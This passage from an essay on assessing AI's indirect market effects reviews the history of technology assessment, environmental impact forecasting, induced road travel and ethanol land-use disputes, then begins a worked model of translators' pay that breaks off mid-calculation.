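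Sensible precautions change how the experts rank the risks. With precautions in place, they put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 12 per cent, about the same as the 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment. This may be because safeguards on a model can stop some attacks but do little about wages. Saeri and colleagues caution that their study design cannot show why some risks fell further than others, and that the percentages summarise the experts' beliefs rather than measured frequencies.

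### No common unit

To rank jobs, phone prices, breaches and deaths on one scale, an assessor has to decide what each is worth relative to the others. The Delphi study's severity scale sets these values without stating them. Its threshold for a catastrophe is more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which implies $100,000 a death. The upper limits of the "substantial" level imply about $1 million a casualty. Those of the "severe" level are 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which implies only $10,000 a death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the steps on their scale may not be equivalent, and they needed some scale to get answers.

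The estimated harm depends heavily on how money is converted into deaths. US regulators usually value preventing a death at about $13 million, which makes $140 billion of extra spending on phones equivalent to about 11,000 deaths. At $100,000 a death, the same spending is equivalent to 1.4 million deaths. An assessor who used the lower value would call the memory shortage a catastrophe, while one who counted only deaths would leave it out.

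Even among market effects, which are all in dollars, the order depends on how an assessor counts. The table assumes, for illustration, pay of $50,000 for a young worker and $80,000 for a white-collar one, and it charges the whole of each loss to AI, which the evidence doesn't justify for jobs:

| Effect | People who bear it | Total a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dearer smartphones | About 1.08 billion | $140 billion | $130 |
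| Missing white-collar jobs | 1.5 million | $120 billion | $80,000 |
| PJM electricity auction | 67 million | $9.3 billion | $140 |
| Young workers' missing jobs | 170,000 | $8.5 billion | $50,000 |

Higher phone prices affect the most people but cost each person the least. White-collar job losses cost each person the most, while the effects on young workers reach the fewest people. Most people would think it worse to lose a first job than to pay $130 more for a phone, but ten thousand people paying $130 each lose far more money in total than one graduate does. Excluding transfers would reduce the phone and electricity totals most, because much of that money goes to chip makers and power companies. It would also reduce the total for job losses, because employers keep the wages they don't pay.

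Benefits belong in the same account, and some are large. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans how much money they would need to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. With 82 million users, that comes to

$98 × 12 × 82 million ≈ $96 billion a year,

for 2024 alone. This is what users gain beyond what they pay, and many pay nothing. It is a direct effect, and it leaves out what non-users gain when a firm passes its savings on in lower prices. Evidence on that is thinner. The Danish study shows people saving time without earning more, so the gain went to employers, to their customers or into extra work, and the records on pay and hours cannot show which.

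On these rough figures, American users' gain in 2024 was about ten times the extra cost of the PJM auction, and it would cover most of the extra money people worldwide pay for phones. But the people paying more for phones, in places like Lagos, are seldom the ones saving an hour a day with AI in places like Chicago.

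## What technology assessment foresaw and missed

Since the late 1960s, people in a field called technology assessment have tried to forecast the indirect effects of new technology. Their record gives some idea of how well AI developers could forecast their products' effects on wages and prices if they tried.

### From television to divorce

Joseph Coates, who ran the US National Science Foundation's technology assessment programme in the 1970s, wrote the field's standard definition in 1976. The International Association for Impact Assessment reproduces it in a short history, *Technology Assessment*. It defines technology assessments as policy studies of how society may change when a technology is introduced, extended or modified, with emphasis on "unintended, indirect, or delayed" consequences. Falling pay for translators would be one such consequence, since it is indirect and takes years.

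Coates also devised a chain of effects that runs from television to divorce. Porter, in *Technology Assessment*, calls it "semi-serious" and sets out its six steps:

1. People have a new source of entertainment at home.
2. They stay in more and go less often to local clubs and bars.
3. Neighbours meet less often and know each other less well.
4. They find it hard to unite over common problems, and feel isolated.
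5. Family members depend on each other for most of their psychological needs.
6. Husbands and wives can't meet such heavy demands, and some divorce.

Coates drew up similar chains for the car and the refrigerator, and those ended in divorce too.

Each step is plausible, but the whole chain is unlikely to hold. If each of its five links had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chain would hold about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The number of possible chains also grows at every step. If every effect had three effects of its own, an assessor starting from one first-order effect would have 3⁵ = 243 sixth-order effects to examine.

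Market effects usually depend on fewer causal links than most social effects. For example, machine translation lowers an agency's costs, the agency cuts its rates, and the translator earns less. If each of the two links again has a 70 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about half the time. Market effects should therefore be easier to foresee, though an assessor would still have to estimate their size.

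### Guy Black's six difficulties

In *Technology Assessment*, a discussion paper for George Washington University, Black (1971) explained why this kind of forecasting is so hard. Black was an economist who had served on the staff of the president's Council of Economic Advisers. The paper uses "second-order" for any by-product of a programme, including pollution as well as market effects, but Black thought it "transparently clear" that the important ones are often social and economic.

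Black gives the example of New England's water-powered mills. If a mill owner built a dam, the law protected people downstream who lost their water, because that harm was direct and easy to foresee. The law did nothing about the poor working conditions and squalid housing that came with the mills.

Black identified six features of technology assessment that make it difficult:

- It is a prediction, about events that lie in the future or may never happen.
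- It concentrates on obscure effects, which arise through links between cause and effect that people barely understand or don't suspect.
- Assessors usually begin before anyone fully understands the direct effects. Programmes often fail to deliver even the results their planners want, so Black wondered how much hope there was of predicting the unplanned ones.
- Nobody has settled what would count as a good or bad outcome, because governments often have no clear policy on the side effects in question.
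- Scholars have never studied many of the causal relationships involved, since nobody thought they mattered.
- Where scholars do understand a relationship, the data they would need to measure it often don't exist, because statistical agencies collect figures on what people already consider important.

The last two difficulties still apply to translators. To forecast their pay, an economist would need the price elasticity of demand for translation and a reliable record of rates, but existing surveys of rates conflict.

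In Black's view, ordinary economic modelling doesn't solve the problem because a good model keeps the main relationships and deliberately leaves out the second-order ones. Elaborate models of national output had also done little better than extending past trends. Black half-joked that technology assessment was the kind of thesis topic graduate students propose and responsible professors discourage. It was still worth attempting because the questions were important.

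Black's remedy was to collect suggested effects from as many people as possible, discard the weak ones quickly and study the rest in depth. Assessors would then draw up a table of every possible decision against every possible outcome, with a probability and a value for each, and compare decisions across all the outcomes. They could do this without knowing which outcome would occur, but someone would have to supply the probabilities, which Black admitted could take far more work than building the table.

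### An office to advise Congress

In the 1960s some members of Congress complained that they had to rely on the executive branch's scientists to judge its own projects. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to get independent, early advice on the likely benefits and harms of new technologies, including economic and social effects. Porter recalls that some supporters of free enterprise had feared technology assessment would become "technology arrestment".

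Congressional committees requested studies from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and a board drawn from both houses and both parties oversaw the work. The process could be slow. In May 1975 Representative George Brown, a board member, asked for hearings on how governments and companies were using technology assessment. The board approved them the following March, and OTA held them in June 1976. OTA's staff summary, *Technology Assessment in Business and Government* (1977), described assessment as "more of an art" than a formal scientific discipline. It also reported that business witnesses wanted conclusions and recommendations, while OTA preferred to offer a range of options.

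By 1995 OTA had produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and case studies. That year a new Republican majority in Congress, seeking a smaller government, cut off its funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), supporters found the reports balanced and authoritative, and credited them with shaping laws on energy, health care and other subjects. Critics said the reports were expensive, sometimes biased and too slow for the legislative calendar, and that other agencies could do the work. Inaccurate forecasting is not among the complaints listed, perhaps because few people had checked the forecasts.

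### What OTA expected computers to do to office jobs

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a study that two congressional committees had requested, made a forecast that can be checked. At the time, about 45 per cent of American workers worked in offices. OTA expected computers to cut the labour needed to handle a given amount of information, but also to make information cheaper, so that organisations would want more of it. It thought the labour saving would probably outweigh the added demand. It expected growth in office jobs to slow, and the total to peak in the 1990s and then fall. Clerical workers would be affected most, but managers would be affected too.

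The second force is the rebound effect, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on its size. OTA put labour at about 85 per cent of the cost of running an office. It also described a forecast by the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin, who assumed that by 2000 a given amount of secretarial work would need only 45 per cent as much labour as in 1977. If other costs stayed the same and prices followed costs, the price of that work would fall to

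0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.5325

of its old level. The number of jobs is the labour per unit of work multiplied by the amount of work, so with an elasticity of demand e, jobs would change by a factor of

0.45 × 0.5325^(−e).

At e = 0.5 this is about 0.62, a loss of more than a third of the jobs. At e = 1.5 it is about 1.16, a gain of 16 per cent. The number of jobs would not change at an elasticity of about 1.27. OTA had no estimate of this elasticity, and said that deciding which force would prevail was "surely a judgment call".

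The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government's official forecaster, expected clerical jobs to grow by 26 per cent between 1982 and 1995. It projected the growth of each industry and assumed that each occupation would keep roughly its past share of the industry's jobs, with some adjustment for technology. OTA argued that this method was likely to underestimate the effect of computers. Leontief and Duchin instead assumed that each task would need less labour over time. They estimated that by 2000 there would be 45 per cent fewer clerical workers and 41 per cent fewer managers than without further automation. OTA objected that their model left out imports.

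US household surveys show roughly what happened, although the government's job categories changed in the meantime:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| OTA: office jobs peak in the 1990s, then fall | No peak: managers and professionals alone rose from about 24 million in 1983 to 41 million in 2000 |
| Bureau: clerical jobs grow 26 per cent, 1982–1995 | They grew by about 12 per cent between 1983 and 1995 |
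| Bureau: at least 644,000 more secretaries and stenographers by 1995 | The number fell by several hundred thousand |
| Leontief and Duchin: clerical share of jobs falls from 17.8 per cent in 1978 to 11.4 per cent in 2000 | It fell to about 14 per cent |
| Leontief and Duchin: managers' share falls from 9.5 to 7.2 per cent | It rose to about 15 per cent |

All three forecasts were partly right. OTA was right that clerical workers would do worst and that the Bureau was too optimistic about them, but wrong about office work as a whole. Leontief and Duchin correctly predicted the direction of change for the clerical share, but not for managers. One possible reason is that cheap information created more work for the people who analyse it and decide what to do about it, which would be a large rebound. Not every manager or professional works in an office, but their numbers grew too much for that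 to explain OTA's error.

Timing was also a problem. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) reviewed 30 years of evidence and projected no decline in demand for clerical jobs. This held for the rest of the century, as the number of clerical workers rose from about 16 million to nearly 19 million. Later, under a newer and broader classification, office and administrative support jobs fell from about 23 million in 2007 to about 18.5 million in 2023. The 2008 recession and the internet both contributed, so it would be generous to count this as OTA's forecast coming true late. A government that had planned retraining for the 1990s would have been more than ten years early.

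OTA was better at predicting how firms would use the technology. It expected almost every office to have a computer by the mid-1990s, and productivity to rise significantly once firms had reorganised their work. US productivity growth did rise after 1995, from about 1.5 to about 3 per cent a year, although office computers were only one cause. OTA also correctly predicted that the cost of handling information would fall and that new information services would follow. It gave no figures for either, so the accuracy of these two predictions cannot be measured.

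Some of the predictions about jobs are also hard to score because OTA hedged them. It said that office employment could keep growing if the economy grew strongly, which it did in the late 1990s. OTA also told Congress that federal employment statistics were poorly suited to detecting the effects of new technology, and that the government should improve them so that it could respond if jobs began to disappear. This was probably its most useful advice, and it did not depend on the forecast.

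### The telephone and the value of thinking about costs

*Forecasting the Telephone* (de Sola Pool, 1983) is the best-known attempt to check old predictions about a single technology. In this retrospective technology assessment, Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, compared what experts and others had said the telephone would do to society with its actual effects.

De Sola Pool credited the best forecasts to people who combined technical knowledge with analysis of costs and markets. In 1878, for example, Alexander Graham Bell told investors that cables would one day connect homes, shops and factories to a central office, much as pipes already brought them gas and water. He pointed out that anyone could use a telephone without training, whereas a telegraph needed a skilled operator. Bell considered what customers would pay for and how a company could supply it. He may also have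 had an advantage that most assessors lack, since people who build an industry can help their predictions come true.

Knowing a market well is not always enough to foresee how a new technology will affect it. Late in 1876 William Orton, president of the Western Union telegraph company, turned down the chance to buy Bell's patents for $100,000, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. Few people knew the existing business of sending messages better than Orton, but the telephone was about to change it.

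Even the direction of an indirect effect can be hard to predict. Telephones made skyscrapers more practical, because without them messengers would have crowded the lifts. They also allowed companies to move factories away from their head offices, which spread cities out. In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) recalls de Sola Pool's view of such uncertainty. If two outcomes each had a 30 per cent chance and a third had 40 per cent, he would forecast the third, and would also forecast that he was wrong, because the other two had a combined chance of 60 per cent.

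Studies of larger collections of forecasts give some support to the idea that costs are a good guide. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) examined 100 forecasts made in 1967 about innovations expected by 2000. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing, which forecasters could already see in 1967. According to Coefficient Giving, a research funder, eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

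Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter periods.

However, these results are mostly about which technologies will arrive, while a wage forecast is about their effects. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined both kinds of prediction by Americans. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all. A developer could therefore predict the price of its next model very well and still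 predict translators' earnings poorly.

Sometimes a forecast gets the technology wrong but many of its effects right. Pew Research Center looked back at a 1982 forecast of electronic information services in the home. The forecast assumed that by the turn of the century Americans would generally use teletext and videotex, which sent pages of text to television sets or special terminals. They never did, but the forecast still got a surprising amount right about life with electronic information. It was based on what people would do with a cheap service, so it mattered less which company or device supplied it. This is encouraging for forecasts about AI as a whole, but it is less help to an assessor estimating the effect of one release, because that effect depends on who the supplier is.

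The forecasts about office jobs are the closest comparison to a wage forecast for AI, and they offer only moderate support for forecasting from costs. OTA, the Bureau, and Leontief and Duchin all reasoned about costs or demand in some form, but disagreed about whether clerical work would grow. Their reasoning was more useful for identifying the workers most at risk than for predicting how many jobs would go, or when. Similarly, an assessor of a translation system could reasonably warn that freelancers who do routine work between well-supported languages are at risk, but should be much less confident about a predicted rate per word.

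### How few forecasts anyone has checked

This evidence comes from a small sample. Black complained in 1971 that people often had faith in predictions but rarely examined their validity rigorously, and it is still hard to find a systematic score for OTA's 750 publications. Researchers have mostly scored lists of inventions, which are easier to mark right or wrong than claims about employment. Fye et al. found that government forecasts needed more interpretation than others before they could be scored, although they succeeded about as often.

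Accuracy may also be the wrong test for some assessments. IAIA describes them as an early warning system, meant to identify trends and risks without predicting exactly what will happen and when. A warning can be valuable even if the harm never comes, especially if people acted on it. Black proposed judging an assessment by comparing what society gains from decisions with and without it, so a mediocre study that officials used could be better than a brilliant one they couldn't understand. Black also observed that decision-makers were notorious for ignoring planning studies, and expected assessments to suffer some of the same neglect.

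According to IAIA, the appliance maker Whirlpool foresaw the arrival of permanent-press fabrics, which need little ironing, and gained an advantage over its competitors by quickly adapting its washers and dryers. This was a forecast of an indirect market effect, because a change in clothing altered the demand for washing machines. But Whirlpool also launched a rubbish compactor in the 1970s without fully assessing its environmental effects, and withdrew it after bad publicity and local bans. Whirlpool did well when the effect was on its own sales. An AI developer would not have that incentive to forecast translators' pay.

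## What environmental impact statements did with price effects

Congress could ignore the Office of Technology Assessment's findings. Environmental impact statements are a closer precedent for compulsory AI assessments, because US law has required them since 1970 and opponents of a project can sue an agency that leaves something out. For most of that time, the rules also required agencies to consider indirect effects, and some of the most important of these effects work through costs and prices.

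### The duty and its rules

NEPA, the law behind the *Seven County* railway case, dates from 1969. Before committing to any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, an agency must describe the effects and the alternatives. Issuing a permit counts as an action, so a private pipeline may need a statement. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, explain that Congress was responding to damage the government had caused through dams, highways and energy projects. NEPA does not dictate the decision, so an agency can still proceed after properly describing the harm. By the early 1990s over 40 countries had similar programmes.

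Early guidance on the Act covered secondary effects, such as the houses and businesses that follow a new highway. In *Preparation of Environmental Impact Statements* (1973), the White House's Council on Environmental Quality told agencies that these effects can be significant and "may often be even more substantial than the primary effects" of a project (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973).

Other parts of this guidance would suit AI well. The Council observed that federal decisions can be "individually limited but cumulatively considerable", and wanted a statement whenever their combined effect was likely to be significant. A rule like that would cover the ten translation releases in the invented example. Agencies that developed new technology had to consider how widely people might use it, and whether further investment would close off alternatives. The Council wanted them to write the statement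 late enough to contain meaningful information and early enough to influence the decision. Collingridge described the same timing problem seven years later.

In 1978 the Council replaced the guidance with binding regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations (1998) defines direct effects as those that occur at the same time and place as the action. Indirect effects come later or farther away but are "still reasonably foreseeable", and may include population growth and changes in land use. The regulations also counted economic and social effects, but an economic effect alone did not require an agency to write a statement. A road whose only effect was to take customers from local shops would not need one. Price effects therefore entered these reviews mainly when they led to physical damage. For example, if a wider road makes driving cheaper, the extra driving is a market effect that produces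 more exhaust.

These regulations no longer exist. The first Trump administration dropped the separate category of indirect effects in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order the regulations were based on, and in February the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew them all. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final on 8 January. The Council had received about 108,000 submissions, about 90,000 of them form letters, and made no changes in response.

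The Act still applies, and since 2023 it has referred to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but each agency now writes its own procedures. After the Supreme Court's *Seven County* ruling, agencies also have wide discretion over how far to trace a project's effects. The federal highway, rail and transit agencies inserted "reasonably foreseeable" throughout their joint rules (Federal Register, 2025). The Eno Center for Transportation's *New NEPA Regulations Narrow Federal Review Requirements* describes the changes to those rules as limited. AAAE's *DOT and FAA Release Updated NEPA Implementation Guidance*, written for airport managers, reports that the Department of Transportation and the Federal Aviation Administration also sought to narrow the effects that reviewers must consider.

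### How accurate the predictions were

An impact statement is a set of forecasts that anyone could check after construction. *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998), a literature review, found that such checks were not widespread.

In the main American audit, from 1987, Culhane, Friesema and Beecher compared 239 forecasts from a representative cross-section of 29 impact statements with what had happened. About 30 per cent were clearly close to the outcome. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were so vague. For example, "some increase in noise" fits nearly any result. Relatively few forecasts were plainly wrong, and the researchers found even fewer unanticipated impacts.

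In a stricter Australian study, Buckley (1991) reviewed 181 statements and found the predictions less than 50 per cent accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments*. This figure is an average of ratios rather than a share of correct predictions, so a prediction that was out by a factor of two in either direction would score 50 per cent. The average was 44 per cent for predictions that were quantified, important and testable. It was 33 per cent where the harm proved worse than expected and 53 per cent where it proved the same or milder.

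A British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, covered 865 predictions from 28 projects, but only 488 of the predictions could be audited. It judged 79 per cent of the auditable predictions accurate or nearly so. These 383 predictions were 44 per cent of the total.

The three audits measured different things, so their percentages can't be ranked. Together they suggest that assessors usually identified the right effects but often got the size wrong or avoided giving one. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, similarly reports in *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* that assessors rarely miss an impact entirely, but commonly predict too much or too little and tend not to admit how uncertain they are.

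Most of these predictions concerned physical things such as noise or water quality. A forecast of how many people will use something new is a better comparison for a price effect. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects* (2013) compared forecast with actual traffic for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, by an average of 106 per cent, and half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 per cent. Forecasts did not improve over the 30 years studied. The paper attributes more of the error to political causes in rail than in roads. An AI developer forecasting its own product's effect on wages would be in a similar position to a railway promoter.

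The problem is partly how agencies use the statements. Ortolano and Shepherd found that project sponsors often commissioned one only after choosing the project and its location, so the result was usually a list of measures to reduce the damage. Few programmes required anyone to carry out those measures. The threat of lawsuits makes statements longer but not more informative. Karkkainen, in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, argues that predictions are inevitably inexact and open to challenge, so agencies protect themselves by substituting quantity for quality.

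Still, the requirement changed some organisations. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, hired several hundred environmental specialists in the 1970s, and some of them learned to stop or change bad proposals from inside. A Dutch evaluation that Ortolano and Shepherd cite found that assessments had led sponsors to withdraw unsound projects or choose better sites. Sponsors may also have dropped some harmful projects before proposing them, which no audit would detect.

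### Why wider roads fill up

Much of the price of driving is time. Suppose a commuter drives 20 kilometres at 40 kilometres an hour, values time at $18 an hour and spends $3 on fuel. The trip takes half an hour and costs $12. If a wider road raises the speed to 48 kilometres an hour, the trip takes 25 minutes and costs $10.50, an eighth less. Handy and Volker describe how drivers respond. In the short term, they change their routes, departure times and destinations, switch from other kinds of transport, or make trips they would have skipped. Over the longer term, homes and businesses move and some households buy another car. Transport researchers call the result induced travel, a rebound effect that offsets the saving in time.

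In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) measured how much driving increases when US cities gain interstate lanes. They could not simply compare cities, because governments build more roads where they expect more traffic. Instead they used old maps, including a 1947 plan for the interstate highways and the 1898 railway network. These influenced where interstates were built but should have little to do with how much people drive today, except through the roads themselves. Duranton and Turner found that 1 per cent more interstate lane length led to 1.03 per cent more driving. The extra driving came from existing residents, commercial traffic and people moving in, and very little of it had shifted from other roads.

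Other estimates are lower. The National Center for Sustainable Transportation's *Background on Induced Travel* gives a range of 0.7 to 1.0 for major roads, reached within three to ten years. In a 2003 Access Magazine article, the planning scholar Robert Cervero complained that opponents of road building were using such figures to hold up projects everywhere, and questioned whether the studies behind them were sound. He examined 24 California freeway projects and confirmed that induced travel exists, but found lower elasticities than earlier studies had. *Does building highways reduce traffic congestion* (Chang, Indra and Maiti, 2020) re-examines Duranton and Turner's result to see how much a single average hides differences among metropolitan areas.

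An example shows what is at stake for an assessor. A city has 1,000 lane-kilometres of motorway that carry 5 billion vehicle-kilometres a year, and plans to widen the network by 10 per cent. With elasticity e, traffic grows by a factor of 1.10^e. At 250 grams of carbon dioxide per vehicle-kilometre, the outcomes are:

| Elasticity | Extra traffic | Traffic per lane | Extra CO₂ a year |
|---|---|---|---|
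| 0 (effect left out) | none | 9.1% lower | none |
| 0.4 | 3.9% | 5.6% lower | 49,000 tonnes |
| 0.7 | 6.9% | 2.8% lower | 86,000 tonnes |
| 1.03 | 10.3% | 0.3% higher | 129,000 tonnes |

An assessor who leaves the effect out will predict noticeably lighter traffic and no extra emissions. The assessor may even predict a reduction, since engines burn less fuel when traffic flows smoothly. If smoother traffic cut emissions per kilometre by 2 per cent, the statement would show a reduction of 25,000 tonnes a year, but any elasticity above about 0.2 would turn that into an increase. Researchers disagree about how large the increase is, but all the estimates above are too high for the original prediction to hold.

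The extra trips have value, as extra translated discharge sheets do, and a city might reasonably widen the road anyway. But an impact statement that leaves out induced travel overstates the relief from congestion and understates the pollution, and both errors make the project look better than it is.

Mandelker (2013), in *Growth-Induced Land Development Caused by Highway and Other Projects*, concludes that NEPA obliged agencies to consider the development that a road would bring, though courts paid limited attention to how the regulations defined cause and foreseeability. In *Induced Vehicle Travel in the Environmental Review Process*, Volker, Lee and Handy (2020) compared the induced travel reported in the environmental reviews of five California highway expansions with estimates from their online calculator. They concluded that reviews often ignore or underestimate induced travel. In a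 policy brief, they explain that the calculator needs little more than the length of the new lanes, existing traffic data and an elasticity from published studies. The lack of a practical method was therefore a poor excuse for leaving induced travel out or underestimating it.

Five projects are a small sample, and Volker and colleagues compared predictions with other predictions, not with traffic counts. In 2006 an Environmental Protection Agency official suggested a cheap way to get better evidence, a study comparing predicted with actual induced travel for 20 completed transport projects. *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, a page kept by AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, lists the idea as archived, with an estimated cost of $100,000 to $249,000.

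### From an ethanol plant to a cleared forest

In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring fuel companies to blend rising volumes of biofuel into petrol and diesel. Corn ethanol from a new factory qualified only if its life-cycle emissions were at least 20 per cent lower than those of petrol. The law required the EPA to count significant indirect emissions in that calculation, including those from changes in land use.

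The reason for counting them became clear within months. Earlier studies had credited ethanol with the carbon that corn absorbs as it grows, which made it about 20 per cent cleaner than petrol. But most of those fields would have grown a crop anyway. In *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land-Use Change*, Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008) followed the missing corn through the world market:

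1. Ethanol plants buy corn, and its price rises by 40 per cent in their model.
2. American corn exports fall by 62 per cent, so buyers abroad pay more or look elsewhere.
3. Farmers in Brazil, China, India and the United States itself respond to higher prices by ploughing forest and grassland.
4. The cleared trees and disturbed soil release the carbon they had stored.

Searchinger and colleagues modelled an extra 56 billion litres of ethanol a year. It used the corn from 12.8 million hectares of American farmland and led farmers worldwide to plough 10.8 million new hectares. The emissions per unit of fuel depend on four quantities:

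G = rC / (ET)

The calculation assumes that each hectare of corn diverted to ethanol causes 0.84 hectares of new land to be cleared, and that each cleared hectare releases 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A hectare of corn yields about 92,000 megajoules of fuel a year, so spreading the release over 30 years gives about 107 grams per megajoule, close to the 104 that Searchinger and colleagues published. Without the land effect, ethanol emits about 74 grams per megajoule. Adding the published 104 brings the total to 178, almost twice petrol's 92. On these figures, ethanol's savings over petrol would take 167 years to offset the carbon released by clearing the land.

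Economists soon disputed the inputs. Hertel, Golub and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of US Maize Ethanol on Global Land Use and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, gave more weight to how markets adjust. Higher prices encourage farmers to grow more on each hectare and shoppers to buy a little less, and ethanol plants sell their leftover grain as animal feed, which replaces some of the missing corn. They found that these responses cut new cropland to 28 per cent of the land diverted. If r is 0.28 in the formula and everything else stays the same, G falls from 107 to 36. If farmers then clear mostly pasture, and C is half as large, G falls to 18. Changing only T, from 30 years to 100, would lower Searchinger's original 107 to 32.

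None of these inputs is easy to observe. The extent to which a higher price raises yields is especially hard to measure, because yields rise for other reasons every year. Plevin, O'Hare and colleagues (2010) varied the uncertain inputs together, and their central 95 per cent range for corn ethanol ran from 21 to 142 grams. Scully, Norris and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon intensity of corn ethanol in the United States*, favoured recent models with small land effects and arrived at less than 4. The published estimates for corn ethanol now include:

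| Estimate | Land-use emissions (grams CO₂e per megajoule) |
|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 |
| California's regulator, 2009 | 30 |
| EPA, 2010 | about 30 abroad, about −2 in the US |
| Hertel and colleagues, 2010 | 27 |
| Plevin and colleagues, 2010 | 21 to 142 |
| California's regulator, 2015 | 19.8 |
| Scully and colleagues, 2021 | 3.9 (range −1.0 to 8.7) |

By Searchinger's accounting, ethanol's advantage over petrol is about 18 grams before counting the land effect, so whether it helps the climate depends on which of these estimates is right.

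### What regulators did with a disputed number

Regulators could not wait for agreement. California's low-carbon fuel standard, adopted in 2009, gives every fuel a carbon score and requires suppliers to lower their average. To account for land use, the state added 30 grams to corn ethanol's score, then cut the addition to 19.8 in 2015 after revising its economic model. At a carbon price of $100 a tonne, a change of 10 grams is worth about 8 cents on a gallon of ethanol, so ethanol producers had a direct financial interest in the model's assumptions.

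In the EPA's 2009 draft, the choice of time horizon and discounting was enough to reverse the result. Ethanol from a typical new gas-fired plant had 16 per cent lower emissions than petrol over 100 years with future emissions discounted, but 5 per cent higher emissions over 30 years without discounting. For the final rule in 2010, the agency chose 30 years without discounting, but it had also revised its models and data. The estimated saving was 21 per cent, just above the required 20. The 95 per cent interval ran from 7 to 32 per cent, so the legal threshold was near the middle of the range. Congress had already exempted plants that were built or under construction, which limited the finding's effect.

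The European Union handled the same uncertainty differently. In 2015 it required fuel suppliers to report estimates of indirect land-use change but did not add them to a fuel's official score. Instead it capped the contribution of food-crop biofuels to its renewable energy target at 7 per cent of transport energy. Regulators can set such a cap without a precise estimate, as long as they know the direction of the effect and its rough size.

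In *Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) examined how farmers had responded to the policy from 2008 to 2016. They estimated that the fuel mandate had raised corn prices by 30 per cent and expanded American cropland by 2.1 million hectares. Emissions from land conversion inside the United States alone came to 38.7 grams per megajoule, where the EPA had expected a small saving. When they put their figure into the EPA's own accounts, corn ethanol's emissions rose to about 116 grams per megajoule, 24 per cent more than petrol's.

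Within months, critics led by Taheripour and Mueller, who work on the models that produce lower estimates, argued that Lark and colleagues had attributed too much of the price rise to the mandate and overstated the carbon lost from land that farmers had cropped before and left idle. Lark's team defended its results. In 2023 the EPA reviewed the literature and reported life-cycle estimates for corn ethanol from 38 to 116 grams, compared with 84 to 98 for petrol.

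This dispute should worry people who would rather monitor market effects than forecast them. Lark and colleagues had satellite images, crop prices and years of records, but they still had to estimate how much corn farmers would have planted without the mandate. Better data narrowed the disagreement about where farmers had ploughed but did not settle that estimate. Records of translators' pay would likewise not show what translators would have earned if an AI system had not been deployed.

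Critics of narrow assessment have the stronger argument about roads. Leaving out induced travel assumes an elasticity of zero, which the evidence rules out, and a crude calculation with a published elasticity would have been much more accurate. Nearly all the estimates for ethanol are also above zero. But defenders of narrow assessment can fairly reply that knowing the direction of the effect was not enough, because the 2007 law set a 20 per cent test and the estimates varied too widely to show whether a fuel passed it. Opponents of counting land-use change eventually won part of that argument in Congress, where a tax law passed in July 2025 removed indirect land-use change from the calculation of the federal clean fuel credit for fuel produced from 2026 onwards. This again treats a disputed quantity as zero.

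## Methods for modelling the indirect effects of an AI system

An assessor who does not want to treat a disputed market effect as zero can estimate it in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the economy they allow to respond. A model of one market needs only a few inputs, while a model of all markets can show where displaced workers and saved money go but needs inputs that nobody has measured well.

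### One market

The simplest useful model covers a single market. In a hypothetical translation market, clients buy 100 million words a year at 10 cents each. Translators receive 90 per cent of the $10 million and agencies keep the rest. An AI system then cuts the price to 4 cents, and the translators' share of revenue falls to 40 per cent because the system now writes the first draft.

Spending changes according to the constant-elasticity formula, so the translators' new income as a fraction of the old is

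(s₁/s₀) × (P₁/P₀)^(1−e)

where s₀ and s₁ are their shares before and after. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending falls to $6.3 million and translators' income falls by 72 per cent, from $9 million to $2.5 million. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending rises to $15.8 million, but translators still earn 30 per cent less than before. They break even at an elasticity of

1 + ln(s₀/s₁) / ln(P₀/P₁) = 1 + ln(2.25) / ln(2.5) ≈ 1.9,

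at which clients would be buying 5.6 times as many words.

Clients save $6 million on the words they already bought, and they also gain from extra words that were worth more than 4 cents to them but less than 10. Against this, suppose that the cheaper translations contain mistakes that a human translator would have avoided, and that these cost readers an average of 1 cent a word. This is equivalent to one $1,000 mistake in every 100,000 words. In millions of dollars a year:

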